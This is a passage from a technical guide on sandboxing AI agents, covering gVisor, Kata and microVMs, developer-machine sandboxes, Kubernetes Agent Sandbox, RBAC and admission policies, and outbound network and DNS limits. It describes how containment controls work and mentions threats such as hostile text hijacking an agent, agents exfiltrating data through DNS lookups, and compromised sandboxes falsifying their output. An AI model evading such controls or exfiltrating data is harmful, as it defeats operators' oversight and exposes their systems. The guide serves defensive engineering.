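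The `errors.csv` script may also need a data-analysis library, which can take longer to load than the sandbox takes to start. *Readie* (2026) reduces this delay with snapshots, saved copies of a sandbox's memory with libraries and data already loaded. The system learns from past requests which snapshots to keep. In a test on 15,000 scripts, this shortened the start-up delay and the total running time. Operators can also keep a pool of sandboxes ready.

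NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that the delay from virtualisation is often small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. This argument works if each session gets a fresh sandbox, but it is weaker if each command does, because the delays add up.

### gVisor or Kata

Most outside opinion ranks Kata's isolation above gVisor's. NVIDIA's red team prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but describes its guarantees as potentially weaker than those of full virtualisation. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) also rates gVisor below Kata, because the host operating system handles some of gVisor's system calls. That reason isn't enough by itself, since a virtual machine monitor makes host calls too. But Andronchik and Lokhmakov's counts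 suggest a real difference in degree, with 13 kinds of call for Firecracker and up to 41 for gVisor.

gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but they have a reply. Go prevents many of the memory errors behind serious security flaws, while the guest kernel in a typical virtual machine is ordinary Linux, written mostly in C. This counts for less than it first appears to. In a microVM the guest kernel is not the last line of defence, so an attacker who takes it over is still inside the virtual machine. The monitor and KVM protect the host, and both Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are written in Rust, which prevents similar errors.

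In April 2026, Superuser, a publication of the foundation that hosts Kata, reported on a panel of four engineers who favoured Kata for agents. Xu Wang founded the project and Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA sits on its architecture committee, so their support is expected. Janet Kuo's support is more notable because she works at Google, where gVisor began. She recommended Kata for agents that run generated code, run shell commands or use the network.

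The main reasons to choose gVisor are practical. It doesn't need hardware support for virtual machines, so it runs well inside a rented cloud machine, where that support is often missing or slow. It can also take memory from the host as a program needs it and return it afterwards, whereas a virtual machine usually reserves its share at the start. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), engineers at Tencent, run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. This shows that gVisor works at very large scale, though a company training its own agents faces less danger than one running strangers' code.

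Compatibility used to be the standard objection to gVisor, and Wang and Zheng still raise it for software build tools. Perot and Chen (2026) answered this objection in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* by running three different agents inside gVisor, along with the Chrome browser, a chat server and Docker itself. One component needed changes because Docker Compose's network name lookup didn't work with gVisor's own network software. Perot and Chen write for the gVisor project and chose the programs themselves, so the demonstration doesn't show whether a particular company's tools will run.

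The choice therefore depends heavily on where the agent will run. If the machines can't run virtual machines efficiently, gVisor is the realistic option. If they can, and code from different customers will share them, Kata's stronger boundary is worth the extra memory and the extra kernel to maintain. The decision is closer for a company running only its own agents, which should run its test suite under gVisor because a missing Linux feature or slow file access will show up quickly. gVisor and Kata also differ in their support for accelerators.

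A team that doesn't need Kata's container interface can use Firecracker directly. *Tracekit Box* uses it because each job can have its own virtual machine without a long wait, and because the host can limit the guest to selected communication channels.

### Where a hardened container is enough

The Superuser panel disagreed about how many agents need this protection. Kuo thought an agent that only summarises text or does calculations may be fine in a standard container. Kaiser replied that even a summariser could misbehave after reading hostile text, and that operators should sandbox every workload they don't fully trust.

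A separate kernel defends against hostile code, so it starts to matter when the agent can run code that nobody has reviewed. Kaiser is right that hostile text can redirect a summariser. But if the agent's program is fixed and its only tools are a few remote services, running it in a virtual machine makes it no harder for a hijacked model to misuse those services.

By this test, the two checkout agents can run in hardened containers because both are fixed programs that reach their tools through the gateway. A hardened container runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities, a working seccomp filter, a read-only file system and firm limits on memory and processor time. It has no access to the host's directories or to the socket that controls the container software. The script that reads `errors.csv` belongs in gVisor or a microVM instead.

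Sekaran and Selajev, who work for Docker, likewise recommend containers for packaged applications, automated test jobs and short-lived tasks. They recommend a microVM when an agent needs administrator rights, its own copy of Docker or a long-lived workspace. Including short-lived tasks in the first list is doubtful, because a script can do damage in a second, and the origin of the code is a better guide than how long it runs.

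A coding agent often needs to build and start containers. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that doing this inside an ordinary container requires elevated privileges, which undermine the isolation, and gives this as a reason to use microVMs. Perot and Chen's demonstration shows that gVisor is another solution, since an agent with full administrator rights inside a gVisor sandbox gains none on the host.

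### Agents on developers' own machines

A developer's laptop is a difficult place to isolate an agent because it holds the source code the agent needs alongside keys, private documents and browser sessions, and the developer wants to work without interruption. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in an isolated environment. Another 35 had never done so, including 21 who had never considered it.

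Prasakis recruited informally, through professional contacts and university forums, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general is probably lower. But 7 of the 35 said the sandbox built into their coding agent was sufficient, and counting them as sandbox users would raise the share to almost half. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor now all have a built-in sandbox, so a survey that counts only separate tools will miss more and more sandbox users.

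**What to forbid.** NVIDIA's red team treats three controls as mandatory on these machines. The sandbox must block network connections to arbitrary sites, file writes outside the agent's *workspace* (the project directory it is working in), and changes by the agent to configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace. The developer should not be able to approve exceptions to the rule on configuration files.

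NVIDIA's least obvious rule is that developers should make any changes to configuration files by hand. Coding tools read these files for commands to run at start-up or after certain events, and they often run those commands outside the sandbox. A change to such a file can therefore have effects that the sandbox doesn't contain.

NVIDIA also wants the operating system to enforce these rules. A coding agent can check a command before starting it, but it can't monitor what the command does once it's running. Operating system restrictions cover every program the command starts.

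**What to put inside.** NVIDIA's red team recommends enclosing the whole coding tool, because many products sandbox only shell commands and leave extensions and file editors outside. The prototypes in Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) instead leave Claude Code, Codex or Pi outside and send every command to a separate Linux sandbox, which can access only the folders and hosts the developer allows. This keeps the agent's login away from the code it runs, but it depends on the agent having no other way to act, a weakness NVIDIA's advice is meant to avoid. Enclosing everything is safer for a tool with many extensions, while Willison's design suits a simple agent that acts only through commands.

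OpenShell uses Linux's own restrictions to enforce much of each sandbox's policy file. Landlock enforces the file rules and seccomp filters system calls, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026). OpenShell blocks all outgoing connections that the policy doesn't list. NVIDIA adds that network rules can differ between programs in the same sandbox, so a policy could let the package installer reach a software library without giving the agent's scripts that access. A team can keep the policy file with its source code and review changes to it.

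Landlock and seccomp do not provide the separate kernel that NVIDIA's red team recommends. Geiger (2026), in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, suggests combining OpenShell with Red Hat's OpenShift sandboxed containers, which use Kata to run containers in virtual machines. The virtual machine gives the agent a kernel separate from the host's, and OpenShell controls which files and hosts the agent may use from inside it.

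**Docker Sandboxes.** Docker runs each agent in its own microVM. It wrote a new virtual machine monitor because Firecracker runs only on Linux and many developers use macOS or Windows. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes five layers: the virtual machine, a filtered network, a private copy of Docker, a choice of workspace, and a proxy that keeps passwords and keys outside the virtual machine. The agent has administrator rights inside the virtual machine because Docker relies on the outer boundary to contain it. According to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026), Docker now offers the same kind of microVM on its own servers.

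The choice of workspace matters as much as the virtual machine. By default, the command that starts a sandbox shares the current directory, and the agent's changes to it appear immediately on the developer's machine. Some project files contain commands that run when the developer commits or builds the code. Because the agent can change these files, the default falls short of NVIDIA's rule on configuration files. Docker advises treating the agent's changes like an untrusted stranger's contribution and reviewing them before committing or building.

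In *clone mode* the agent works on a private copy of the project, and its changes reach the developer's copy only when the developer fetches them. The agent can't alter the original, but it can still read it, including any passwords stored in the project directory. A third mode shares no project directory. Clone mode is the better default for an agent that works unattended.

**SideKernel.** Prasakis built SideKernel for Macs after asking 33 current and former sandbox users what had given them trouble. Eight mentioned networking, eight mentioned repeating their setup, and seven mentioned file sharing. SideKernel uses Apple's virtualisation software to start a microVM with a small Linux kernel from the Kata project. It shares the current directory automatically, carries over the developer's Claude Code settings and keeps the login in a proxy outside the virtual machine. A switch cuts off all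 network traffic except the connection to Claude.

Prasakis acknowledges that some of this convenience weakens security. The agent can change or delete anything in the shared directory, and SideKernel automatically makes network services inside the sandbox available on the Mac. The network switch also offers less control than a list of approved sites.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 tests of built-in features, such as whether pasting an image works. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru each passed 12. SideKernel did better than Docker at sharing files but worse at networking. The tests came from Prasakis's own survey and didn't measure security or speed, so the tie shows only that SideKernel and Docker offer a similar number of conveniences. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

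*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), published by Kudelski Security in November, compares four sandboxes that cover both sides of the main choice for a laptop: nono and OpenShell rely on Landlock, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported tests of four sandboxes, two of which TNG had developed, against six kinds of attack. None blocked everything, but TNG judged each of them better than no sandbox.

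A developer who has never used a sandbox should probably start with the one built into the coding agent, because it requires almost no work. A microVM is worth the extra trouble for unfamiliar projects, unattended work and agents that install a lot of software.

### The sandbox as software to maintain

The software that enforces any boundary becomes part of the trusted computing base. That software is the Sentry, the Gofer and the host kernel in gVisor, and the virtual machine monitor, KVM and the programs that start and connect the VMs in Kata.

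Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that developers of the software underlying sandbox products typically had fixes ready on the day a coordinated announcement made a flaw public. Some sandbox products adopted a new version immediately, but others lagged by more than 471 days, and outsiders couldn't tell which version one hosted service was running. Before choosing a product, a buyer should ask which version of the underlying software it contains and how soon it gets updates.

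An update also has no effect on a sandbox already running the old version. NVIDIA recommends destroying and rebuilding long-lived sandboxes on a schedule, for example weekly for virtual machines, so that secrets and leftover files don't build up. This schedule also sets a date by which each update will take effect.

Some risks remain even with every patch in place. gVisor's developers warn that their sandbox does not stop attacks that infer secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor, and that virtual machines have a similar limitation. gVisor's *Security Model* also warns that an attacker who can reach a vulnerable service over the network may not need to break the sandbox.

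## Running isolated agents on a shared cluster

A developer can start a sandbox by hand, but a company with thousands of agents needs software that finds a machine for each sandbox, starts it quickly and deletes it afterwards. Kubernetes already does similar work for ordinary programs. A shared cluster also adds a risk, because an agent with permission to change it can disrupt services unrelated to the agent's task.

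### Why the usual Kubernetes units fit agents badly

Most programs on Kubernetes run as a *Deployment*, a set of identical copies. Kubernetes can replace any copy because none stores anything important. A *StatefulSet* runs numbered copies that each have their own storage, such as a group of database servers.

An agent's workspace has only one copy. It holds files and installed packages that the agent will need later, and it may sit idle for hours while the agent waits for a person. According to the Kubernetes project's blog, an engineer can approximate this with a StatefulSet with one replica, a network service and a storage volume, but managing all three for every agent becomes very difficult when there are many agents.

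Agents also need new environments quickly. According to the same post, starting a pod adds about a second. A user waiting for an agent will notice that delay, though it matters little when a team releases a new version of a service. Since microVMs boot much faster, most of the second is probably spent on Kubernetes' work, such as choosing a machine and connecting the network. The wait is far longer on a new *node* (a machine in the cluster). AWS Labs' *Agent Sandbox on EKS* gives a figure of 60 to 90 seconds for the first gVisor pod on each node.

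### One request, from claim to deletion

Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced Agent Sandbox, an open-source project within the Kubernetes community that adds new kinds of object for running isolated agents. Kubernetes users store an object describing what should exist, and a controller changes the cluster until it matches. The project's overview, Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, describes four kinds. Running the checkout agent's script that reads `errors.csv` would involve all four.

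Before the agent asks for anything, the team that runs the cluster writes a *SandboxTemplate*, which sets the software image, resource limits and security settings. The team also creates a *SandboxWarmPool*, which refers to the template and keeps a number of sandboxes running in advance. Each of these is a *Sandbox*, the project's central object, which manages one pod with a stable network name and, optionally, storage that survives a restart.

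When the agent asks to run its script, a tool server behind the gateway creates a *SandboxClaim*. The controller assigns a waiting sandbox to the claim, and the pool starts a replacement. If the pool is empty, the agent waits for a new sandbox. The sandbox's pod then carries the claim's name and unique ID, so other services can match it to the request. In AWS Labs' setup, the template named in the claim determines whether the script runs in a plain container or in gVisor. The tool server, not the agent, should therefore choose the template.

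The tool server can reach the sandbox through the project's Sandbox Router, a proxy that forwards each request to the right pod. Kubernetes' usual shortcut for connecting directly to a pod doesn't work with gVisor or Kata. If the agent stops to wait for a person, the controller can pause the sandbox and resume it later. The controller deletes the sandbox at a fixed shutdown time, even if the agent has crashed.

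Persistent storage is compatible with Podala Narasimha's advice to use a fresh sandbox for each session if each sandbox lasts through one user's session, including any pauses, and never passes to another user or returns to the pool.

### Selecting the runtime and hardening the pod

Agent Sandbox creates pods and relies on gVisor or Kata to isolate the code inside them. The simplest example in the project's overview specifies neither, so a team that copied it unchanged would normally get an ordinary container.

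An engineer selects the boundary by setting `runtimeClassName` in the pod's description. This field refers to a *RuntimeClass*, a cluster object that specifies which software the node should use to run the pod. On GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, `gvisor` selects gVisor and `microvm` selects a microVM. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* explains that nodes with sandbox software carry a *taint*, a mark that keeps other pods off the node unless they are configured to tolerate it. GKE automatically sends a pod with the right RuntimeClass to one of these nodes.

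A pod without the field can tolerate the taint and run on the same node without a sandbox. Google recommends checking whether a pod has a sandbox by reading its RuntimeClass from the cluster's records. Running a command inside the pod is less trustworthy because a compromised sandbox could falsify its output.

The boundary can also change without anyone noticing. AWS Labs' test script uses gVisor on a standard cluster in EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. On EKS Auto Mode, where Amazon also manages the nodes and gVisor isn't available, the script uses a plain container, and the agent still works. A team that relies on gVisor should make the cluster reject any pod in its sandbox namespace that lacks the right RuntimeClass.

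Podala Narasimha has published a hardened configuration for running code that an agent writes:

| Field | Published setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `apiVersion` | `agents.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1` | Identifies the version of Agent Sandbox's interface (now `v1beta1`) |
| `namespace` | `agent-sandboxes` | Puts the sandbox in a namespace whose pods have no permissions on the cluster |
| `labels` | `agent-sandbox` | Lets monitoring rules find the pod |
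| `runtimeClassName` | `gvisor` | Gives the pod gVisor's separate kernel |
| `automountServiceAccountToken` | `false` | Leaves out the token that pods normally receive for calling the Kubernetes API |
| `runAsNonRoot` | `true` | Stops the container from starting as the administrator |
| `seccompProfile` | `RuntimeDefault` | Requests the container software's default filter on system calls |
| `image` | An address ending in a digest | Fixes the exact contents of the image, so nobody can substitute another under the same name |
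| `allowPrivilegeEscalation` | `false` | Stops a program from gaining more privileges than the one that started it |
| `readOnlyRootFilesystem` | `true` | Prevents changes to the installed software |
| `capabilities` | Drop `ALL` | Removes every Linux capability |
| `limits` | 1 processor, 1 GiB of memory, 512 MiB of temporary disk | Stops the script from taking the node's resources |
| `volumes` | 512 MiB at `/workspace` | Provides temporary space for the script's files, which disappears with the pod |

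A team with a warm pool would put the pod settings in its SandboxTemplate, so that every sandbox in the pool has them. These settings suit a short script better than a coding agent, which may need to install system packages or use more than a gigabyte of memory. The configuration also has no shutdown time, so a team would have to add one or delete the sandbox after each session. Network rules are separate, though teams on GKE can include them in the template.

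### What Google's speed figures measure

Royal and Hockin (2026), who both work for Google, report in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* that GKE can allocate 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster, with 90% of allocations taking 200 milliseconds or less. That is much faster than the usual one second for a new pod.

The figures cover handing over sandboxes already running in a warm pool. They don't include starting a sandbox from nothing, loading the agent's files or running its first command. Royal and Hockin don't give the number of nodes, the size of the pool or how long the cluster kept up this rate. At 300 a second, a pool of 3,000 sandboxes would be empty in ten seconds without replacements.

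Other clusters may be much slower without tuning. The Kubernetes project's configuration guide suggests letting the controller process 150 claims at once on a busy cluster. It has separate advice for sustained rates above about 30 claims a second, which is a tenth of Google's figure.

An idle warm pool also costs money. To reduce this cost, Google offers a second, cheaper reserve of suspended virtual machines that can refill the pool. For sandboxes already in use, *Introducing Agent Sandbox* (Royal, 2025) describes Pod Snapshots, a GKE-only feature that saves a running pod to storage and frees its processor and memory. In its own tests, Google Cloud moved personal assistants similar to OpenClaw to GKE Agent Sandbox and fitted over 40% more agents on each virtual processor, at more than 30% lower cost per agent. Google's posts give different times for resuming a suspended agent, seconds in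 one and milliseconds in another, so a team should time this with its own agents.

### Agent Substrate

Each sandbox in Agent Sandbox is still a pod, so it adds work for the Kubernetes *control plane*, the software that stores the cluster's objects and decides where pods run. Google Cloud says standard Kubernetes can handle thousands of long-running services, but that millions of tool calls lasting less than a second each would overwhelm the control plane.

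Google introduced Agent Substrate in May 2026 to deal with that load. The programs it runs are called *actors*. Substrate keeps a pool of computing capacity running on Kubernetes and assigns more actors to it than can run at once. When an actor has to wait for a model or a person, Substrate saves its state to storage and gives its place to another. It restores the first actor when there is more work for it, which takes less than a second according to the documentation. Substrate uses its own small control plane to handle these moves, and either gVisor or a microVM can isolate the actors.

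*Agent sandboxing* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Google has donated Substrate and gVisor to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes. Benjamin Elder, a Google engineer, told Anthony's publication that all traffic passes through a layer that applies policy, so an agent can reach only what someone has explicitly granted.

Substrate should save a lot of computing capacity if agents are idle as often as Google says, but Google's announcements include no figures for the savings. The design also moves some security work from Kubernetes to Substrate's control plane. If actors start and stop without new pods, Kubernetes' checks on new pods will not run for each actor, so the control plane has to enforce equivalent rules and becomes part of the trusted computing base. Saved snapshots also need protection because they can contain any private data the agent had in memory. A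 company with a few thousand agents probably doesn't need Substrate.

### Limits on authority over the cluster

gVisor and Kata contain the code that an agent runs. They don't restrict the requests that an agent's tools send to the Kubernetes API server, and one permitted request can take a service offline.

The basic control is *role-based access control*, or RBAC. A role lists the actions allowed on particular kinds of object, usually within one namespace. An administrator assigns it to a person or to a *service account*, the identity Kubernetes gives a program. For example, a role could let the checkout agent's tool server read pods and logs in `prod-payments` but nothing elsewhere. Podala Narasimha recommends read-only roles by default and no cluster-wide role that allows changes. The agent's roles should also exclude reading stored secrets, running commands inside other pods, creating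 tokens for service accounts and editing roles, because each of these could give the agent more authority.

*Pod Security Standards* control what kinds of pod may run in a namespace. Podala Narasimha applies the strictest level, called restricted, to the namespaces for agents, tools and sandboxes. This level rejects pods that request special privileges on the node or access to its directories. The hardened configuration above meets this standard, but it would also do so without gVisor or a memory limit, because the standard requires neither.

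RBAC checks the type of a request but not its contents, so a role that lets the checkout agent scale the service from three copies to six also lets it scale the service to zero.

Kubernetes' *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy* can check the number of copies. After a request passes the role check, the API server tests its contents against short expressions that an administrator wrote. Podala Narasimha's published policy requires the number to be greater than zero. It also blocks deletions and any change in the namespaces that run the cluster or the agents. The policy applies only to service accounts in the `agents` namespace, so a human engineer can still shut a service down. If the API server can't evaluate the policy, it rejects the request.

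In the same design, Podala Narasimha deliberately repeats the API server's rule against scaling to zero in the tool gateway. The gateway has more information about the task and can refuse sooner, while the API server's rule still applies if someone with a stolen agent token bypasses the gateway.

A team shouldn't copy the published policy unchanged, because it doesn't cover the route the agent's requests normally take. Agents in this design can't contact the API server. A tool server contacts it for them, using a service account in a namespace that the policy doesn't cover. Podala Narasimha's description of the whole system says that such policies should also match tool identities, and adding them would fix this. The policy also covers only Deployments and StatefulSets, which leaves RBAC to protect everything else. Before relying on the policy, a team should check that it refuses a test request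 from every account the agent's tools use.

### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google manage

In October 2026, Podala Narasimha called sandboxing the largest gap between the three main managed Kubernetes services. Google and Microsoft offered managed sandboxes, but customers of Amazon's EKS had to install and update gVisor or Kata themselves. Amazon narrowed the gap in November with Nitro Sandboxes.

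AWS's Nitro Sandboxes give each pod its own virtual machine, which runs beside the customer's rented one and takes processor time and memory from it (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM*). GKE's microVMs instead run inside the rented machine, which requires nested virtualisation, a feature many machine types don't support. For many EKS customers, Nitro Sandboxes therefore remove one of the main practical reasons to choose gVisor.

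| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed boundary | Nitro Sandboxes, a Firecracker microVM for each pod | Pod Sandboxing, a Kata virtual machine for each pod | GKE Sandbox, with gVisor or a microVM for each pod |
| Agent Sandbox controller | Customer installs it | Customer installs it | Google manages it |
| Warm pools | Through the customer's controller | Through the customer's controller | Managed |
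| Main restrictions | No GPU passthrough; at most five sandboxes per virtual processor | Needs Azure Linux and machines that support nested virtualisation | MicroVMs need machines that support nested virtualisation |

InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes the restrictions on Amazon's product and reports that customers get half the compute on machines whose processor cores each run two threads at once. Amazon doesn't charge extra for the sandboxes, but losing half the compute could still make them expensive.

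AWS describes performance as near-native, which customers should test on their own programs. Vaughan-Nichols considers the product trustworthy because the underlying Nitro system dates from 2017. That record is good evidence that the software separating the virtual machines is trustworthy, but weaker evidence for the new components that launch and manage the sandboxes. An optional confidential mode also protects a sandbox from the host's administrators. This mode can withhold secrets until the sandbox proves cryptographically what it is running.

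Microsoft's service runs Kata on its own Hyper-V. According to Microsoft's *Pod Sandboxing (preview) with Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)*, a pod with no specified resource requirements gets a virtual machine with one processor core and 2 GB of memory. That is a lot for an agent that mostly waits, so AKS customers should set the size themselves. The table lists the requirements in the Kubernetes project's guide to Agent Sandbox on AKS as of July 2026.

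Google manages the most for the customer, including the controller and the warm pools. But a company already using Amazon or Microsoft has little reason to move to Google, because it can install the same open-source controller and use the same four objects. Podala Narasimha recommends keeping the rules about what an agent may do identical on every cloud and changing only provider-specific settings, such as the RuntimeClass name. Pod Snapshots don't fit this approach because they are available only on GKE.

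### When tenants need separate nodes or clusters

*Tenants* are users, teams or workloads that share hardware but must not be able to interfere with one another. One way to separate them is to give each tenant its own Kubernetes namespace, since roles, resource limits and network rules can be set per namespace.

However, a namespace divides only the cluster's records, so pods from different namespaces can run on the same node and share its kernel. By default, they can usually contact one another over the network. All namespaces depend on the same API server, and some objects, including nodes and cluster-wide roles, don't belong to any namespace. In its comparison of sandboxes, AWS Labs notes that network rules and RBAC can protect ordinary containers from other pods but don't protect the host's kernel.

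The programme AWS (2026) published for November's KubeCon conference included a demonstration that used namespaces to separate hundreds of tenants, and a talk by Todd Neal, an AWS developer, arguing that agent pods should have a virtual machine boundary. Both approaches can be right, depending on whether tenants can run their own code. Namespaces are reasonable for teams in one company whose agents use a few fixed tools. Once agents write and run code for different customers, each customer needs a separate kernel. Kubernetes' *Kata Containers Isolation* recommends Kata for clusters with several tenants and for highly untrusted code.

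In Kubernetes' *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS*, each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine, but all users share one public address. A proxy reads a header in each request to decide which agent receives it. A routing mistake could give one user access to another's agent, so the proxy needs as much care as the virtual machines.

**Separate nodes.** Giving each tenant its own nodes is the main protection when tenants run untrusted code in ordinary containers, because a kernel flaw then exposes only one tenant's pods. With gVisor or Kata, separate nodes are a second layer in case the sandbox fails. They also reduce the risk of leaks through shared processors. The drawback is that tenants can't use each other's spare capacity, which is hard to justify for hundreds of small customers but reasonable for a few large or sensitive ones. Even a company with only one tenant should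 keep sandboxes off the nodes that run cluster services or tool servers that hold credentials. GKE partly does this already, since its standard clusters need at least one group of nodes without sandboxing for system software.

**Separate clusters.** Tenants on separate nodes still share an API server, so a mistake in a cluster-wide role or a flaw in the control plane can affect all of them. A separate cluster removes this shared dependency but adds another control plane to pay for, update and secure. It is worthwhile when tenants need to administer cluster-wide objects themselves, or when a contract or regulator requires full separation.

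A separate cluster also makes sense when the agent's job is to operate clusters. Podala Narasimha's design lets such an agent run in a management cluster and administer the others from there. The agent's sandbox and policies are then outside the clusters it can change. Its credentials for those clusters still need the same narrow roles and admission rules.

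## Limiting network connections

An agent with narrow permissions on the cluster can still send whatever it has read to any address it can connect to. Limits on outbound connections prevent data theft more directly than any other limit because they apply where data would leave, regardless of how the agent got the data or why it is sending it. NVIDIA's red team lists them first among its mandatory controls, partly because an attacker also needs a connection to control a machine remotely.

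### Default-deny in both directions

According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod can send and receive any traffic until an administrator creates a policy that covers it. After that, in each direction the policy covers, the pod can use only the connections that some policy lists. A *default-deny* policy covers every pod in a namespace and lists no connections. The administrator then adds policies for the connections each pod needs.

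When one pod connects to another, the sender's egress rules and the receiver's *ingress* rules, which cover incoming traffic, must both allow it. The checkout planner can call the tool gateway only if the planner's policy allows traffic to the gateway and the gateway's policy allows traffic from the planner. Ingress rules also stop a compromised sandbox from contacting an agent directly. Similarly, NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate parallel AI agents* explains that when agents share a machine, OpenShell gives each sandbox its own default-deny policy, so the agents can't reach one another.

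Kubernetes accepts network policies even if the cluster's network software can't enforce them, in which case they do nothing. A pod that starts before the software has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while, so the policy should be in place before a warm pool starts its first sandbox.

Standard Kubernetes network policies can only add permissions, so one team's policy can allow connections that another team meant to block. Amazon's EKS now offers cluster-wide rules that no namespace can override. The example in AWS's *Enhance Amazon EKS network security posture with DNS and admin network policies* blocks every pod from reaching the metadata service, an internal address that can return a machine's cloud credentials.

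Sandboxes differ in the network access they allow by default. Hosted sandboxes from E2B and Vercel have outgoing internet access unless the customer restricts it. On the evaluation group METR's own platform, a Kubernetes sandbox has no internet access unless the task's settings grant it. Accounts of GKE Agent Sandbox conflict. Podala Narasimha describes its networking as default-deny, while Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* reports that it blocks private networks but allows the public internet until the customer adds a policy. A team should write its own policy rather than rely on either description.

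### One connection, from name to address

Suppose the checkout planner calls its model at `bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com`, a domain name for Amazon's model service. Networks deliver traffic to numerical addresses, so the planner must first look up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS). AWS's *Use Network Policies with EKS Auto Mode* describes what happens next on EKS. Cilium, open-source network software for Kubernetes, works similarly.

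A proxy intercepts the lookup and checks the name against the policy. If the policy allows the name, the proxy passes the lookup to the cluster's DNS service, which asks a resolver outside the cluster. The answer contains one or more addresses and a time limit, which the network software records in a table. When the planner opens its connection, a filter in the node's kernel looks for the destination address in the table and drops the connection if the address is missing or has expired.

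Some products add a proxy after this check or use one in its place. Vercel's firewall reads the host name that a program sends at the start of an encrypted connection and rejects a forbidden destination before any data moves. According to Docker's *Policies*, web traffic can leave Docker Sandboxes only through a proxy on the developer's machine.

Listing the model service's addresses directly avoids the lookup, but outside services often change their addresses. An outdated list may block the model or allow connections to a stranger who now has one of the service's old addresses. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* recommends fixed addresses only as a last resort.

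Name-based rules keep working when a service's address changes, but the kernel still filters only by address. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* warns that the filter can't distinguish between services that share an address, so a rule that allows one allows them all. Checking the host name on every connection is stricter. Vercel does this, as does the sandbox company Tensorlake, according to its *Updating egress policies on running sandboxes*.

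### Why lookups need their own limits

An agent that can look up any DNS name can send data out even when the policy blocks every other connection, because the cluster's DNS service may forward the name to servers outside the company. NVIDIA therefore recommends limiting lookups to designated, trusted resolvers. A trusted resolver still forwards lookups, so the policy should also limit which names the agent can look up.

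DNS answers also need protection, because the filter allows any address returned for a permitted name. Anyone who can falsify an answer can therefore add an address to the list. Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* advises intercepting only lookups sent to the cluster's own DNS service. Tigera's *DNS policy* describes a competing product that also accepts addresses only from trusted DNS servers.

### A policy with three destinations

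Podala Narasimha has published a Cilium policy for pods labelled as agents. It allows them three destinations:

| Destination | Port | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster's DNS service | 53 | Looking up any name |
| Pods in the tool gateway's namespace | 8080 | Calling tools |
| `bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com` | 443 | Calling the model |

Cilium blocks all other connections, including those to the Kubernetes API server. The second rule covers every pod in the gateway's namespace, so there is good reason to run only the gateway there.

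The lookup rule is too loose because its pattern, `*`, matches every name. The checkout agents need to look up only the gateway and the model service, and Cilium lets an administrator list those names instead. The list has to include the gateway's full internal name. A team should test the change, because programs in some small container images stop trying other forms of a name after one refused lookup.

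The policy also has no ingress section, so by itself it leaves incoming traffic open. Podala Narasimha writes that the agents' namespace should start from default-deny in both directions, which requires a separate policy.

Agents with different tasks need different allowlists. Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* gives two sandboxes separate Kubernetes identities and lets only one of them reach GitHub. Copying a project from GitHub works in that sandbox and fails in the other until the administrator adds a second policy.

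### Equivalents on Amazon, Microsoft and Google

The three large clouds offer their own name-based rules, with different requirements and limits.

| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | `ApplicationNetworkPolicy` | Name filtering in Advanced Container Networking Services | `FQDNNetworkPolicy` |
| Requirement | Nodes that EKS Auto Mode launched | Azure's Cilium networking and a paid add-on | GKE Dataplane V2 |
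| Can it restrict lookups? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stated limit | No effect on other nodes | Possible slowdown above 1,000 requests a second | 50 addresses per policy and 100 per host name |

AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025) announced name-based rules for EKS Auto Mode before Podala Narasimha wrote that EKS has none of its own. A team that isolates its agents with gVisor can't use these rules, because gVisor isn't available on Auto Mode. The team still needs Cilium or a compulsory proxy, as Podala Narasimha recommends.

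Microsoft doesn't say how much traffic slows above 1,000 requests a second. Podala Narasimha takes this threshold to apply to each pod. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model is unlikely to reach it, but a busy gateway shared by many agents might.

Podala Narasimha says Google allows up to 50 addresses for each name, but Google's own page applies that limit to a whole policy. Neither limit matters much for a single model service. A long list of large websites could exceed the limit for a policy, and a team with such a list should consider a proxy instead.

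Shared addresses are a more serious problem on GKE. Podala Narasimha's policy for GKE allows one domain name, that of Google's model service in one region, but Google Cloud says its APIs share a range of addresses, so this rule probably lets the agent reach other Google services. VPC Service Controls, a separate Google product, limits where data can go within those services even if the caller has valid credentials. Podala Narasimha mentions it as an additional layer, but an agent that handles private data on GKE should have it from the start.

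### When a task needs packages or web pages

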